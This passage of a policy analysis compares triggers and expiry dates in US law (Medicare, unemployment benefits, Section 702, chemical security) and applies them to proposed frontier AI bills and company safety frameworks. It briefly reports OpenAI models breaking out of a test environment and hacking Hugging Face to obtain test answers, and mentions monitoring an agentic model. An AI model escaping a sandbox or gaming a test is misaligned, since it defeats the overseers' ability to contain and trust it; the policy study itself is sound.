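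The bill also has a timing flaw. A provisional order lapses after 45 days. A company has ten days to request a hearing on the order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide, so the decision may not be due until day 40. If it then comes more than five days late, the provisional order will have lapsed, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect. A second provisional order would require materially different facts, so a dangerous model could go back into use because of a late hearing. The bill should extend the provisional order for a week or two when the decision is late, with a firm limit so that the Secretary can't gain time by stalling.

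The same method could keep a whole statute from lapsing by accident. If Congress had not voted by the expiry date, the agency could extend the safety duties once, for a year, by publishing a new finding that the risk persisted. Congress could still end them sooner by passing a bill. The extension should not apply to the preemption, because its supporters can easily get a vote in Congress.

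## How triggers and expiry dates have worked in other fields of law

In other fields of American law, triggers that pay people have tended to last, while triggers that take money from an organised group have tended to fail. Expiry dates have ended several rules that most legislators wanted to keep, while many other rules were renewed with little scrutiny. This record is mostly discouraging for AI, because a trigger there would impose costs on a few rich companies.

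### Medicare's cancelled cuts

In 1997 Congress put a trigger on the fees that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. Each year officials set a target for total spending on doctors' services, which grew with practice costs, patient numbers, GDP per person and changes in the law. If spending exceeded the target, a formula called the sustainable growth rate held down the next year's fees for every doctor in the country. With S for the year's spending, T for its target and g for the growth allowed next year, the formula was

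adjustment = 0.75 × (T − S)/S + 0.33 × (total T − total S since 1996)/(S × g)

Suppose doctors' services cost $84 billion against a target of $80 billion, the accumulated overspend was $10 billion and g was 1.05. The two terms would be −3.6% and −3.7%, which add up to −7.3%, but the law limited the adjustment to −7%. If practice costs had risen by 2%, fees would therefore fall by about 5%.

A cut of about that size took effect in 2002. Congress then passed 17 laws between 2003 and 2015 to cancel or postpone later cuts. Many of these laws kept fees up temporarily, then let them drop to the level the formula would have produced, so the next cut kept growing. If a formula requires a 5% cut every year and Congress suspends it for five years, the cut due at the end is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The actual cut had reached 21% in April 2015, when Congress repealed the formula by votes of 392–37 in the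 House and 92–8 in the Senate.

Nobody seriously disputed the indicator, which was how much Medicare had spent. The problem was that the formula penalised doctors collectively, so a doctor who ordered fewer tests lost income and still took the same cut as everyone else. Doctors are also well organised, and their patients worried about losing access to them.

The trigger did have some effect, because budget rules treated each cancelled cut as new spending, and Congress offset most of the cost with savings elsewhere, largely in health care. An AI trigger would lack even that protection, because cancelling a safety audit costs the Treasury nothing.

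Scheduled changes to AI thresholds could build up in the same way as the growing cut. If a statute lowered its compute threshold threefold a year and Congress suspended the schedule for three years, the threshold would fall 27-fold at once when the suspension ended. Companies would then have a strong argument for another suspension. A drafter could limit each step to threefold regardless of earlier suspensions, but the threshold would then stay too high for longer.

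### A board repealed before it met

Congress tried a stronger Medicare trigger in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Medicare's chief actuary would project the growth of spending per patient over five years and compare it with a target based at first on inflation. If the projection exceeded the target, a new Independent Payment Advisory Board of 15 experts had to propose cuts. The cuts would take effect unless Congress passed equivalent savings or three-fifths of the Senate voted to waive that requirement. If the board had no members, the health secretary had to write the proposal.

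The trigger for Medicare's Independent Payment Advisory Board never fired. In the first determination, in 2013, Medicare spending per person was projected to grow about 1.2% a year, against a target of about 3%. No president nominated anyone to the board. Opponents called it a rationing panel, although the statute forbade it to ration care. In 2017, Medicare's trustees projected that the trigger would first fire in 2021, but Congress repealed the board in February 2018.

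This is the closest precedent for an AI law whose heavy duties take effect only at a future level of capability. A dormant trigger has opponents from the day it passes, because the people it would burden can see it coming, but few defenders, because nobody has yet gained anything from it. Repeal also looks harmless while the indicator is low. The board's elaborate protections applied to its proposals, and an ordinary bill was enough to abolish the board.

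The analogy is limited because the board would have taken billions of dollars a year from hospitals, drug companies and others. A test or an audit costs a frontier developer a small part of what it spends on training, so the company has less reason to fight it. The Medicare record suggests keeping each triggered step small, since the cut of about 5% went through and the cut of 21% did not.

### Unemployment benefits that extend themselves

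The trigger with the best record is in the US Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970. Most states ordinarily pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. When unemployment in a state crosses a threshold, the programme adds more weeks without a vote, and the state and federal governments normally split the cost.

| Trigger | Unemployment must be at least | And compared with earlier years | Extra weeks |
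|---|---|---|---|
| Required in every state | 5% insured rate, over 13 weeks | 120% of the average for the same weeks in the last two years | Up to 13 |
| Optional | 6% insured rate, over 13 weeks | No comparison | Up to 13 |
| Optional | 6.5% total rate, over three months | 110% of the same months in either of the last two years | Up to 13 |
| Optional, with the one above | 8% total rate, over three months | 110% of the same months in either of the last two years | Up to 20 |

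Once the benefits start in a state, they must continue for at least 13 weeks, and once they stop, they cannot restart for at least 13 weeks. This prevents the repeated switching on and off that a company near the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would experience. In 2020 the programme switched on in almost every state within months of the pandemic's arrival.

This example also shows that even a government statistic can become a poor measure of the problem it is supposed to track, as training compute has. The insured rate counts only people who are drawing regular benefits, so it can fall when people use up their 26 weeks without finding work. In 2009 the national unemployment rate reached 10%, while the insured rate peaked at about 5%. Before that recession, only about a dozen states had adopted the better trigger, which is based on total unemployment. Many more did so after Congress temporarily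 offered to pay the whole cost.

The comparison with earlier years caused a different failure, because it could end benefits while unemployment was still high. Suppose a state's unemployment rate was 5% in 2008 and 10% in each of the next three years. Benefits would have continued in 2010, because the rate was twice the 2008 level. They would have stopped in 2011, because the rate was the same as in the previous two years. To prevent this, Congress let states look back three years instead of two.

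An AI trigger that measured only the pace of progress would have the same flaw during a plateau, so duties about existing models should depend on the level of capability instead.

Congress also weakened this trigger at a bad time. In 1981 it raised the threshold for the insured unemployment rate from 4% to 5% and stopped counting people on extended benefits in that rate. By the end of 1982 unemployment was above 10%, and Congress had created a separate emergency programme.

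Congress has passed emergency programmes of this kind in every major recession since, each with an expiry date, which allows an unusually direct comparison with the permanent trigger. The programme that began in 2008 lapsed several times in 2010, once from early June until late July, and Congress restored the missing payments afterwards. Payments under the permanent trigger continued without new legislation, except in states that had tied the trigger to the temporary federal money.

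### Two security laws with broad support

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards began in 2006 under a law with a three-year limit, and Congress extended them repeatedly. They combined a simple threshold with official judgment. Any site that held more than a set quantity of one of about 300 listed chemicals had to fill in a screening survey. The Department of Homeland Security then decided which sites were high-risk and required them to adopt a security plan and admit inspectors. By 2023, there were about 3,200 high-risk sites.

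In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to renew the programme. The Senate tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The programme's authority expired days later. Inspectors could then visit only if a company invited them, and the government could no longer check people with access to dangerous chemicals against its terrorist watchlist. More than a third of earlier inspections had found at least one security gap. Two years later Congress still hadn't revived the programme.

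There is no good measurement of the harm this caused. Attacks on chemical plants are so rare that two quiet years would be likely with or without inspections. An AI safeguard against catastrophe would be just as hard to assess after a lapse, and someone would surely cite the lack of a disaster as proof that the safeguard was unnecessary.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Congress gave it a ten-year term, which ran out during a government shutdown, according to DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026).

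| Dates | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a temporary renewal |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under a spending law |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a stopgap |

The latest extension came in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). At the start of December 2026, the law was days from its third lapse in fifteen months. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Thirty-five business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce, have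 asked for the ten-year renewal, partly because AI now finds and exploits software flaws quickly.

The opposition is narrow. A House committee unanimously approved a long renewal, and a similar Senate bill has sponsors from both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Paul, who now chairs the responsible Senate committee and wants the renewal to limit government pressure on social media companies. His complaint is mainly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials as the law. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of conflating the two.

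Before the law first lapsed, the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that without its protections, companies might share less and the market for some security services might collapse. Data Protection Report (2025) found that sharing continued during the first lapse, but that companies had to reassess their legal risks. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of security companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change. He said the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, and that the fight over renewal had distracted from other cybersecurity policy. He also urged a medium-term renewal to give lawmakers time to update the law for AI.

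The damage was limited partly because Congress could repair some of it afterwards. The February renewal applied retroactively from September 30, 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A legislature can restore legal protection for something a company did last month, but it can't go back and test a model released last month or inspect a chemical plant as it was then. A lapse in safety duties would therefore do more lasting damage than this example suggests, while a lapse in the FRONTIER Act's protection for auditors would be fairly easy to fix.

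Obernolte's draft AI bill would extend the information-sharing law through fiscal 2035 but end the powers of its own AI standards center after three years, Roll Call reports. Companies would be spared another round of stopgap extensions, but the center would be exposed to one when its powers expire.

### Section 702 and the surveillance that outlived its statute

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed intelligence agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual court order for each target. Congress created it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it several times, most recently in 2024 for two years. Agencies had nearly 350,000 targets a year, and Americans' messages to those people could end up in the same database. Each renewal has therefore brought a fight over whether officials should need a warrant to search the database for an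 American's messages.

The two-year term was due to end on April 20, 2026. Days earlier, Republican leaders in the House proposed a five-year renewal with some changes, then an 18-month renewal. PBS reported that about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking the 18-month renewal. Shortly after 2 a.m., the House agreed by voice vote to a ten-day extension.

On April 29 the House passed a longer renewal with modest reforms, including prison terms for deliberate misuse and a requirement that government lawyers approve some searches in advance. The Senate would not accept the package because Republican hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. It sent back a 45-day extension, and hours before the deadline the House passed it by 261–111 (Michigan Public, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026).

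By early June a three-year deal seemed possible. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting head of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to renew the surveillance power while he was in line for the job. Trump in turn said he would oppose any extension without an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). A last attempt at a short extension failed in the House on June 11, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Members left for a recess, and the law expired on June 12.

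Surveillance continued anyway because, under the original act, any order or directive already in force lasts until its own end date. The surveillance court approved a year of collection on March 17, 2026, so agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies keep their protection from liability in the meantime and that the court can still compel them to cooperate. The court did so in 2008, when Yahoo resisted a directive issued under an earlier law that had just expired. After March 17, 2027, the government will generally need a separate order, backed by probable cause, for each target.

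A drafter of an AI law could borrow this clause. If the duty to hire an auditor expired, every audit contract already in force could continue to the end of its term, with the same access to the company and the same penalties for obstruction. That would give Congress up to a year to correct an accidental lapse.

A drawback of the clause is that it removes much of the pressure to act. By November 20, more than five months after the power expired, Congress had not renewed it. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted a vote before the new Congress arrived. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long sought a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform.

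Wyden has a point, because the expiry date forced members to debate searches of Americans' messages in detail, which a permanent law would probably not have done. But a quarrel over one appointment, rather than that debate, decided the outcome in June. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow floor votes on reforms. If EPIC is right, the procedure would have needed to guarantee votes on the main amendments as well as on renewal.

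### The assault weapons ban

In 1994 Congress imposed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. People could keep those they already owned. The law also ordered an early study of its effects, so it had both the expiry date and the evaluation that supporters of temporary legislation usually ask for.

Christopher Koper and colleagues completed an updated evaluation of the ban for the National Institute of Justice in 2004, shortly before it ended. They compared the guns that police recovered in several cities before and after 1994. The share that were assault weapons had fallen by 17% to 72%, depending on the city. But these weapons had been used in only about 2–8% of gun crimes before the ban, and the country still had an enormous stock of the larger magazines. The researchers concluded that it was too early for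 a firm judgment and that any effect on gun violence was likely to be small at best.

Both sides could use that conclusion. Ten years had been too short to test a rule that worked by letting an old stock gradually shrink. AI audits should produce evidence faster, because a model's working life is much shorter than a rifle's. A rule to prevent rare catastrophes is harder to test, because even a decade without one would be weak evidence that the rule had worked. Evaluators of AI duties should therefore look at intermediate results, such as security flaws that auditors found and companies fixed.

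In March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to add a ten-year renewal of the federal assault weapons ban to a bill protecting gun companies from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and the Senate rejected it 90–8. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, President George W. Bush said he would sign one but did little to get it passed, and the ban ended in September. Because the ban had an expiry date, its opponents did not have to win a vote to end it.

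### Decisions, gridlock and rubber stamps

The expiry of a temporary law may be a considered decision. The clearest American example is the independent counsel statute, which let a court appoint prosecutors to investigate senior officials. It expired in 1999 after Congress held hearings. Attorney General Janet Reno and Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel who had investigated President Clinton, both opposed renewal. The Justice Department replaced the statute with its own rules for special counsels.

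Nothing comparable happened with chemical security, where the House voted 409–1 to keep the programme, about as clear a sign of support as Congress can give. The assault weapons ban falls in between, because it had many sincere opponents but the House never voted on renewal. Counting all three as successful sunsets would badly overestimate how often expiry dates remove bad laws.

Renewals need the same scrutiny. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have continued it every year since. The act also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, but Congress ignored this requirement for more than forty years. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are better designed because each renewal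 needs a new written finding, though officials could start copying the previous quarter's finding.

Where the government controls the legislative timetable, legislators are more likely to renew a law without scrutiny than to let it lapse by accident. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974. Successive versions stayed in force for more than 25 years, until permanent legislation replaced them. A British AI law with a sunset clause would therefore be less likely to lapse by accident than an American one.

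The best evidence on how often reviews change anything comes from American states. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which agencies would close on set dates unless the legislature renewed them. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that 36 states had adopted such laws within five years, and that six had since repealed them and six more had suspended them. The reviews had often improved how agencies worked, but they took a lot of legislators' time.

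In 1982 Common Cause, the campaign group that had promoted sunset laws, surveyed their results. States had by then reviewed about 1,500 agencies. They had ended nearly one in five, changed almost a third and kept just under half with little or no change. That is a much better record than the rubber-stamping critics describe. However, Common Cause had an interest in finding success, and many of the agencies that closed were small boards, some barely active, which count the same in this tally as large regulators.

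Reviews have rarely ended occupational licensing rules, which licence holders are prepared to defend. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons looked for every case in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, and in 2015 they reported only eight in about 40 years. Reviewers had often recommended ending licences, but members of the licensed occupations usually persuaded legislators to keep them. Licensed AI auditors would be in the same position to lobby for keeping their licences.

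None of these studies compares similar agencies with and without an expiry date, so they can't show how many agencies would have closed or changed without one. Party control may matter more than the quality of a review. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked federal domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003 and found that a programme was more likely to end when the sitting Congress differed politically from the one that created it. An AI law passed in 2027 might face a very different Congress in 2030, whatever the evaluation found.

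Texas has kept one of the strongest sunset review systems. A permanent commission with its own staff reviews each agency about every twelve years, and legislators have adopted around four-fifths of its recommendations since 2001. But a careful review does not guarantee that legislators will vote in time. In 2017, a bill to extend the Texas Medical Board and four other agencies failed during a fight over unrelated legislation, including a bill on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to keep the agencies open.

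The effect of an expiry date also depends on the type of provision that expires. The Congressional Budget Office counted more than $500 billion in fiscal 2024 spending on activities whose authorization had expired. Congress can keep funding a programme without renewing the law that authorizes the money. The chemical inspectors also had funds, but they had lost their legal power to inspect. An expiry date would therefore be fairly harmless on the AI standards center's budget authorization but harmful on its power to license auditors or demand information.

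### What frontier AI has and lacks

| Case | Clear indicator | Organised defenders | Guaranteed vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended unemployment benefits | Yes, though it drifted | Unions | None needed | In force since 1970 |
| Medicare fee formula | Yes | None to speak of | None needed | Cancelled 17 times, then repealed |
| Medicare payment board | Yes | None to speak of | On its proposals only | Repealed unused |
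| Chemical plant security | No trigger for expiry | Chemical companies | No | Lapsed in 2023 |
| Cyber information sharing | No trigger for expiry | Business groups | No | Two lapses, then short renewals |
| Section 702 | No trigger for expiry | Intelligence agencies | No | Expired, but collection continues |
| Assault weapons ban | No trigger for expiry | Gun-control groups, against stronger opponents | No | Ended in 2004 |

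A clear indicator helps a trigger work, but the two Medicare triggers had one and still failed. Frontier AI has no clear indicator yet. Government statisticians publish unemployment rates every month and have no stake in whether benefits start, whereas AI developers calculate their own training compute. The standards center could publish a regular set of measurements, for several years if possible, before anything expensive depended on them. But AI indicators will probably always be easier to dispute than unemployment rates, because AI tests go out of date in a year or two, while unemployment has meant roughly the same thing for decades.

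Organised defenders matter more. Preemption of state AI laws would have many, but safety duties would have very few. By contrast, every member of Congress has constituents who notice when their unemployment payments stop.

A legislature can build support for legal duties by attaching a benefit to them. Businesses lobby for the information-sharing law because it protects them from lawsuits. An AI law could give developers a limited legal protection that applied only while they met their safety duties and ended if those duties ended. Companies that wanted to keep the protection would then have to lobby to keep the duties too. The protection could make developers less careful, so it should cover something narrow, such as sharing information about dangerous capabilities with competitors and the government.

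But defenders couldn't save the chemical programme, which the industry supported, and 35 business groups haven't yet secured a long renewal of the information-sharing law. Both laws had enough support to pass, but someone needed to hold a vote, so a guaranteed vote would probably have rescued them. Section 702 is different because the House did vote on several extensions in 2026 and rejected some, as members disagreed about warrants and then about Pulte. For the assault weapons ban, nobody knows how a House vote would have gone.

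Congress hasn't guaranteed that it will vote on frontier AI. It forgot the six-monthly meetings it was supposed to hold on national emergencies, which is a reason not to rely on a law that merely instructs it to vote. The law on closing military bases uses a more reliable method. Under a 1990 act, an independent commission sent the president a single list of bases to close. If the president approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list within 45 days. Congress let the list stand in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, although every closure hurt some member's district.

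An AI statute could treat renewal the same way. An independent evaluator would recommend which safety duties to keep, and they would continue unless Congress rejected the recommendation by a set date, so gridlock would preserve the safeguards. The comparison is weakest on who loses. Base closures hurt only a few districts, so a majority of members was always willing to let the list through. Large AI developers can lobby every member, and they could ask Congress to repeal the whole procedure, as opponents of the Medicare board did.

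## How each design is evaded, weakened or blocked in AI policy

A company can legally avoid an AI trigger by arranging its models, subsidiaries or accounts so that no indicator crosses the threshold. Expiry dates are harder to avoid, but opponents know years in advance when to fight. Legislators can also give up either device in negotiations before a law passes, and have done so several times since 2025.

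### Staying below a threshold

The simplest way to stay under a compute threshold is to train efficiently. Anthropic did this with most of its 2026 models, presumably without trying to avoid the threshold, since it wants the threshold lowered. A ban on deliberate avoidance would therefore do little, but a test based on total development spending would still cover such a company.

Companies could also split a model's training between affiliates. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model under California's SB 53. But the law, in the copy published by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and each company could argue that it used less. SB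 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add affiliates' revenue together but not their compute.

A court might well reject that argument, because both texts count the original training run towards the total. Adding "together with its affiliates" to the compute test would settle the question for related companies. Unrelated companies need a different rule, or a startup that slightly adjusted a downloaded frontier model could become a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines sensibly treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

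Rules that pool a company's money with that of its affiliates also depend on how they define an affiliate. The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives covers an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is surely a drafting slip, but a company facing fines of $1 million a day would have a reason to litigate it. A model statute by Dean W. Ball covers direct and indirect control, and treats 25% of the votes as control. Under that definition, a lab with no sales could meet the revenue threshold because its largest corporate investor's revenue would count. Some investors would presumably keep their share of the votes just below 25% to avoid this.

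A company can also dispute how much of its spending counts as development. Suppose it spends $15 billion on chips over three years and says that 60% of their use was serving customers. Only $6 billion would then count, putting the company below the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion threshold for a licensed verifier. Section 3 of the bill lists the subjects on which the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may write regulations, but the list doesn't include how to divide the cost of shared chips or how to count training compute. The bill should add both, and presume that all spending on shared chips counts as development unless the company proves otherwise with its usage logs.

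The bill's emergency orders already address distillation, since an order against a frontier model also applies to later models trained largely on its outputs. The compute threshold has no equivalent provision, but a drafter could add one using the same wording.

### A rich laboratory with no revenue

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act had a much larger gap. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that under the draft, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all, while state laws use revenue only to decide which frontier developers owe the heavier duties.

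*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a section-by-section review from the Canary Institute, gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the lab run by Ilya Sutskever. The lab had raised over $3 billion, enough to train a model above 10^26 operations, but because it had no revenue, it could have done so without telling anyone.

In July, the FRONTIER Act dropped the revenue requirement for the basic duties and based the heavier duties mainly on spending, with a much lower revenue requirement. The table applies each text to two imaginary labs. Each has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spent $3 billion on AI over three years.

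| Text | Lab with no revenue | Lab earning $20 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports | Transparency and incident reports |
| June draft | Nothing | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency and incident reports | The same, plus a safety framework, annual audit and registration |

The spending test covers the second lab, whose $60 million over three years exceeds the bill's $50 million minimum. The first lab still escapes the framework, the audit and the duty to send the government a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of models. Since the transparency report is due only when a model is deployed, such a lab would have to file only incident reports if it kept its models in-house. Dropping the revenue test from the large tier, as suggested earlier, would close this gap.

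### Complying on paper

Some companies above a threshold do very little to comply. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose safety framework describes its practices in cursory, general terms but still meets California's requirement to publish one. California can't do much about this, because its law specifies the topics a framework must cover but not how good it must be. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment. That should work if the Under Secretary writes demanding rules, which is far from certain.

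Auditors create a similar problem. Illinois will let companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. The June draft would have licensed auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest, but in July the sponsors kept licensing only for the verifiers of very large developers. Other large developers would hire unlicensed auditors. The developer and auditor couldn't own stakes in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings, but an auditor who wanted to be rehired the next year would still have a reason to go easy on the developer.

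A developer might also test one version of a model and release another. Neither House text requires proof that the two are the same. The Canary review proposes that developers register a digital fingerprint of the tested model and that the auditor check it against the model customers use. This would be inexpensive and hard to evade, but companies adjust their models often, so the regulator would have to decide which changes require new tests. Test results can also understate what a model can do, so a low score alone should never end a duty.

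A company can also choose to pay the fine rather than comply. At $1 million a day, a year of defiance on one count costs $365 million, or about 1% of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion. The review suggests a daily fine of $1 million or 0.1% of annual revenue, whichever is greater, which would cost the same company $30 million a day, or about $11 billion a year. Existing enforcement is stronger than the current fine alone suggests, however, because the Attorney General can also ask a court to order compliance, and defying a judge is much riskier than paying a penalty.

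### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Developers wrote capability triggers before legislators did. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Both companies promised stronger safeguards once their models reached certain capability levels, and both have since rewritten those promises.

OpenAI made its main revision to the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Part of this was relabelling, because the old scale measured risk after safeguards, while OpenAI now measures capability first and then judges whether safeguards reduce the risk enough.

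The clause about rivals was a real change, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attached conditions to it. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, called the "high" threshold for cyberattacks vague and the "critical" threshold extremely high.

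Anthropic's largest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on February 24, 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, the company dropped its earlier commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It also moved its strongest security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing its models, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

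The revision also raised the threshold for automated research. Previously, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The revised threshold required a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

Four more versions had followed by July. Under the latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if models could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling is a demanding test, because if models normally gain the equivalent of nine times as much compute in a year, they would have to gain 81 times as much. Even so, METR's estimate for October 2026 put Anthropic's progress at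 1.9 times its earlier rate, very close to double.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the February changes. The first is that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The second is that crossing a threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to admit that it had crossed one.

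Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes from the same history that Anthropic changed its requirements "when inconvenient" and has now more or less given up on firm commitments. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, noting that the old policy always had an escape clause in a footnote, that existing safeguards stayed in place, and that the new risk reports cover some models used only inside the company. But they also think Anthropic's argument about rivals should have led it to lobby harder for regulation.

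The reasoning about rivals is sound, and it supports a statutory trigger, which would bind competitors at the same time. But the revisions are evidence that a company shouldn't control its own threshold. A law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks enforces whichever version is current, and Anthropic issued five versions in under five months. Companies can also write a separate document for legal compliance, as Anthropic has. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its wider practice.

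The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a reason within 30 days after a significant change. A company could therefore weaken a threshold, cross the old one the next day and wait a month to explain why. A better rule would let companies strengthen a threshold immediately but require 90 days' notice before weakening one, and would apply the old threshold to any model already in training. This would prevent last-minute changes, but a company that planned ahead could still weaken a threshold before it started training.

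A company's own threshold can still change how it handles a model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal projects that didn't yet meet the new controls. The threshold did not keep Astra off the market, since the model was in public use by October.

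The wording of OpenAI's rule helped, because the company acted when it could not rule out the capability. Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies once the company determines that its models have reached it. When evidence is poor, safeguards therefore start sooner under OpenAI's rule. A statute should use that rule for cheap precautions such as security and monitoring, and require stronger evidence before it stops a release.

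### Using an expiry date as leverage

No American frontier AI law has reached an expiry date, so predictions about renewal must rely on other fields and on how politicians have bargained so far. The Canary review expects that under the June draft's three-year term, whichever side liked the deal less in 2029 would let it lapse. That would probably be the side with less to lose if it ended. Companies would want the federal deal renewed if states had strong laws ready to resume, but otherwise they could wait for the audits to end.

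Companies would also know the expiry date years ahead. They could save their lobbying money for the final year, when legislators would be paying attention, and commission studies of compliance costs to appear then. An independent evaluation helps against this only if it comes out before the companies' campaign, which is another reason to make it due a full year before expiry.

Supporters of the duties would find a quiet period harder to deal with. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it within days of the news that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Rep. Erin Houchin used the escape as an argument for the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). If a sunset date fell in a year without such an event, opponents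 would say the danger had passed, even if the safeguards had prevented one.

Counting near misses is the best available remedy. The bill requires reports of any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one was hurt, and from January 2028 the Under Secretary would give Congress an annual summary. Supporters of renewal could then cite escapes and thefts in a year without a public disaster. But the summary would be anonymous and combine all the companies' reports, so it would have much less political force than a disaster at a named company.

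Legislators may also refuse to renew a law unless they get something else in return. The June draft used a friendlier version of this tactic by including a long extension of the law on sharing cyber-threat information, which business groups badly wanted. When AI duties come up for renewal, they could be the popular item to which someone attaches an unrelated demand. A rule allowing only amendments about AI would help, but either house can waive its own rules.

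A sunset clause can do harm before it takes effect. H.R. 9363, a separate Obernolte bill that the House Science Committee approved 29–0, would set up a voluntary AI center on $20 million a year and end it after five years. The Canary review found that confidentiality would also end for everything companies had told the center. A company that knew this would share less as the date approached. Adding one sentence to keep earlier reports confidential after the center closes would solve the problem.

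### How the designs fared in negotiation

The bar on state AI laws began in 2025 with a ten-year term and no federal safety rules in return. The House passed that version on May 22 as part of President Trump's budget bill, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*.

In late June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who opposed the proposed bar on state AI laws, agreed with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas to cut its term to five years. Under their deal, the bar would apply to states that took money from a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, but it would spare laws protecting children and creators unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI (Jackson, 2025, *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Might Only Prevent State AI Laws*). Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the whole provision.

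Cutting the moratorium from ten years to five hadn't helped because its length was never the main objection. Blackburn had said she saw no need for any moratorium that would stop states from protecting their citizens. The shorter version would still have blocked state rules for five years without putting anything in their place.

Obernolte and Trahan offered federal duties in exchange for preemption. Their two texts of 2026 differ sharply on what expires.

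| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
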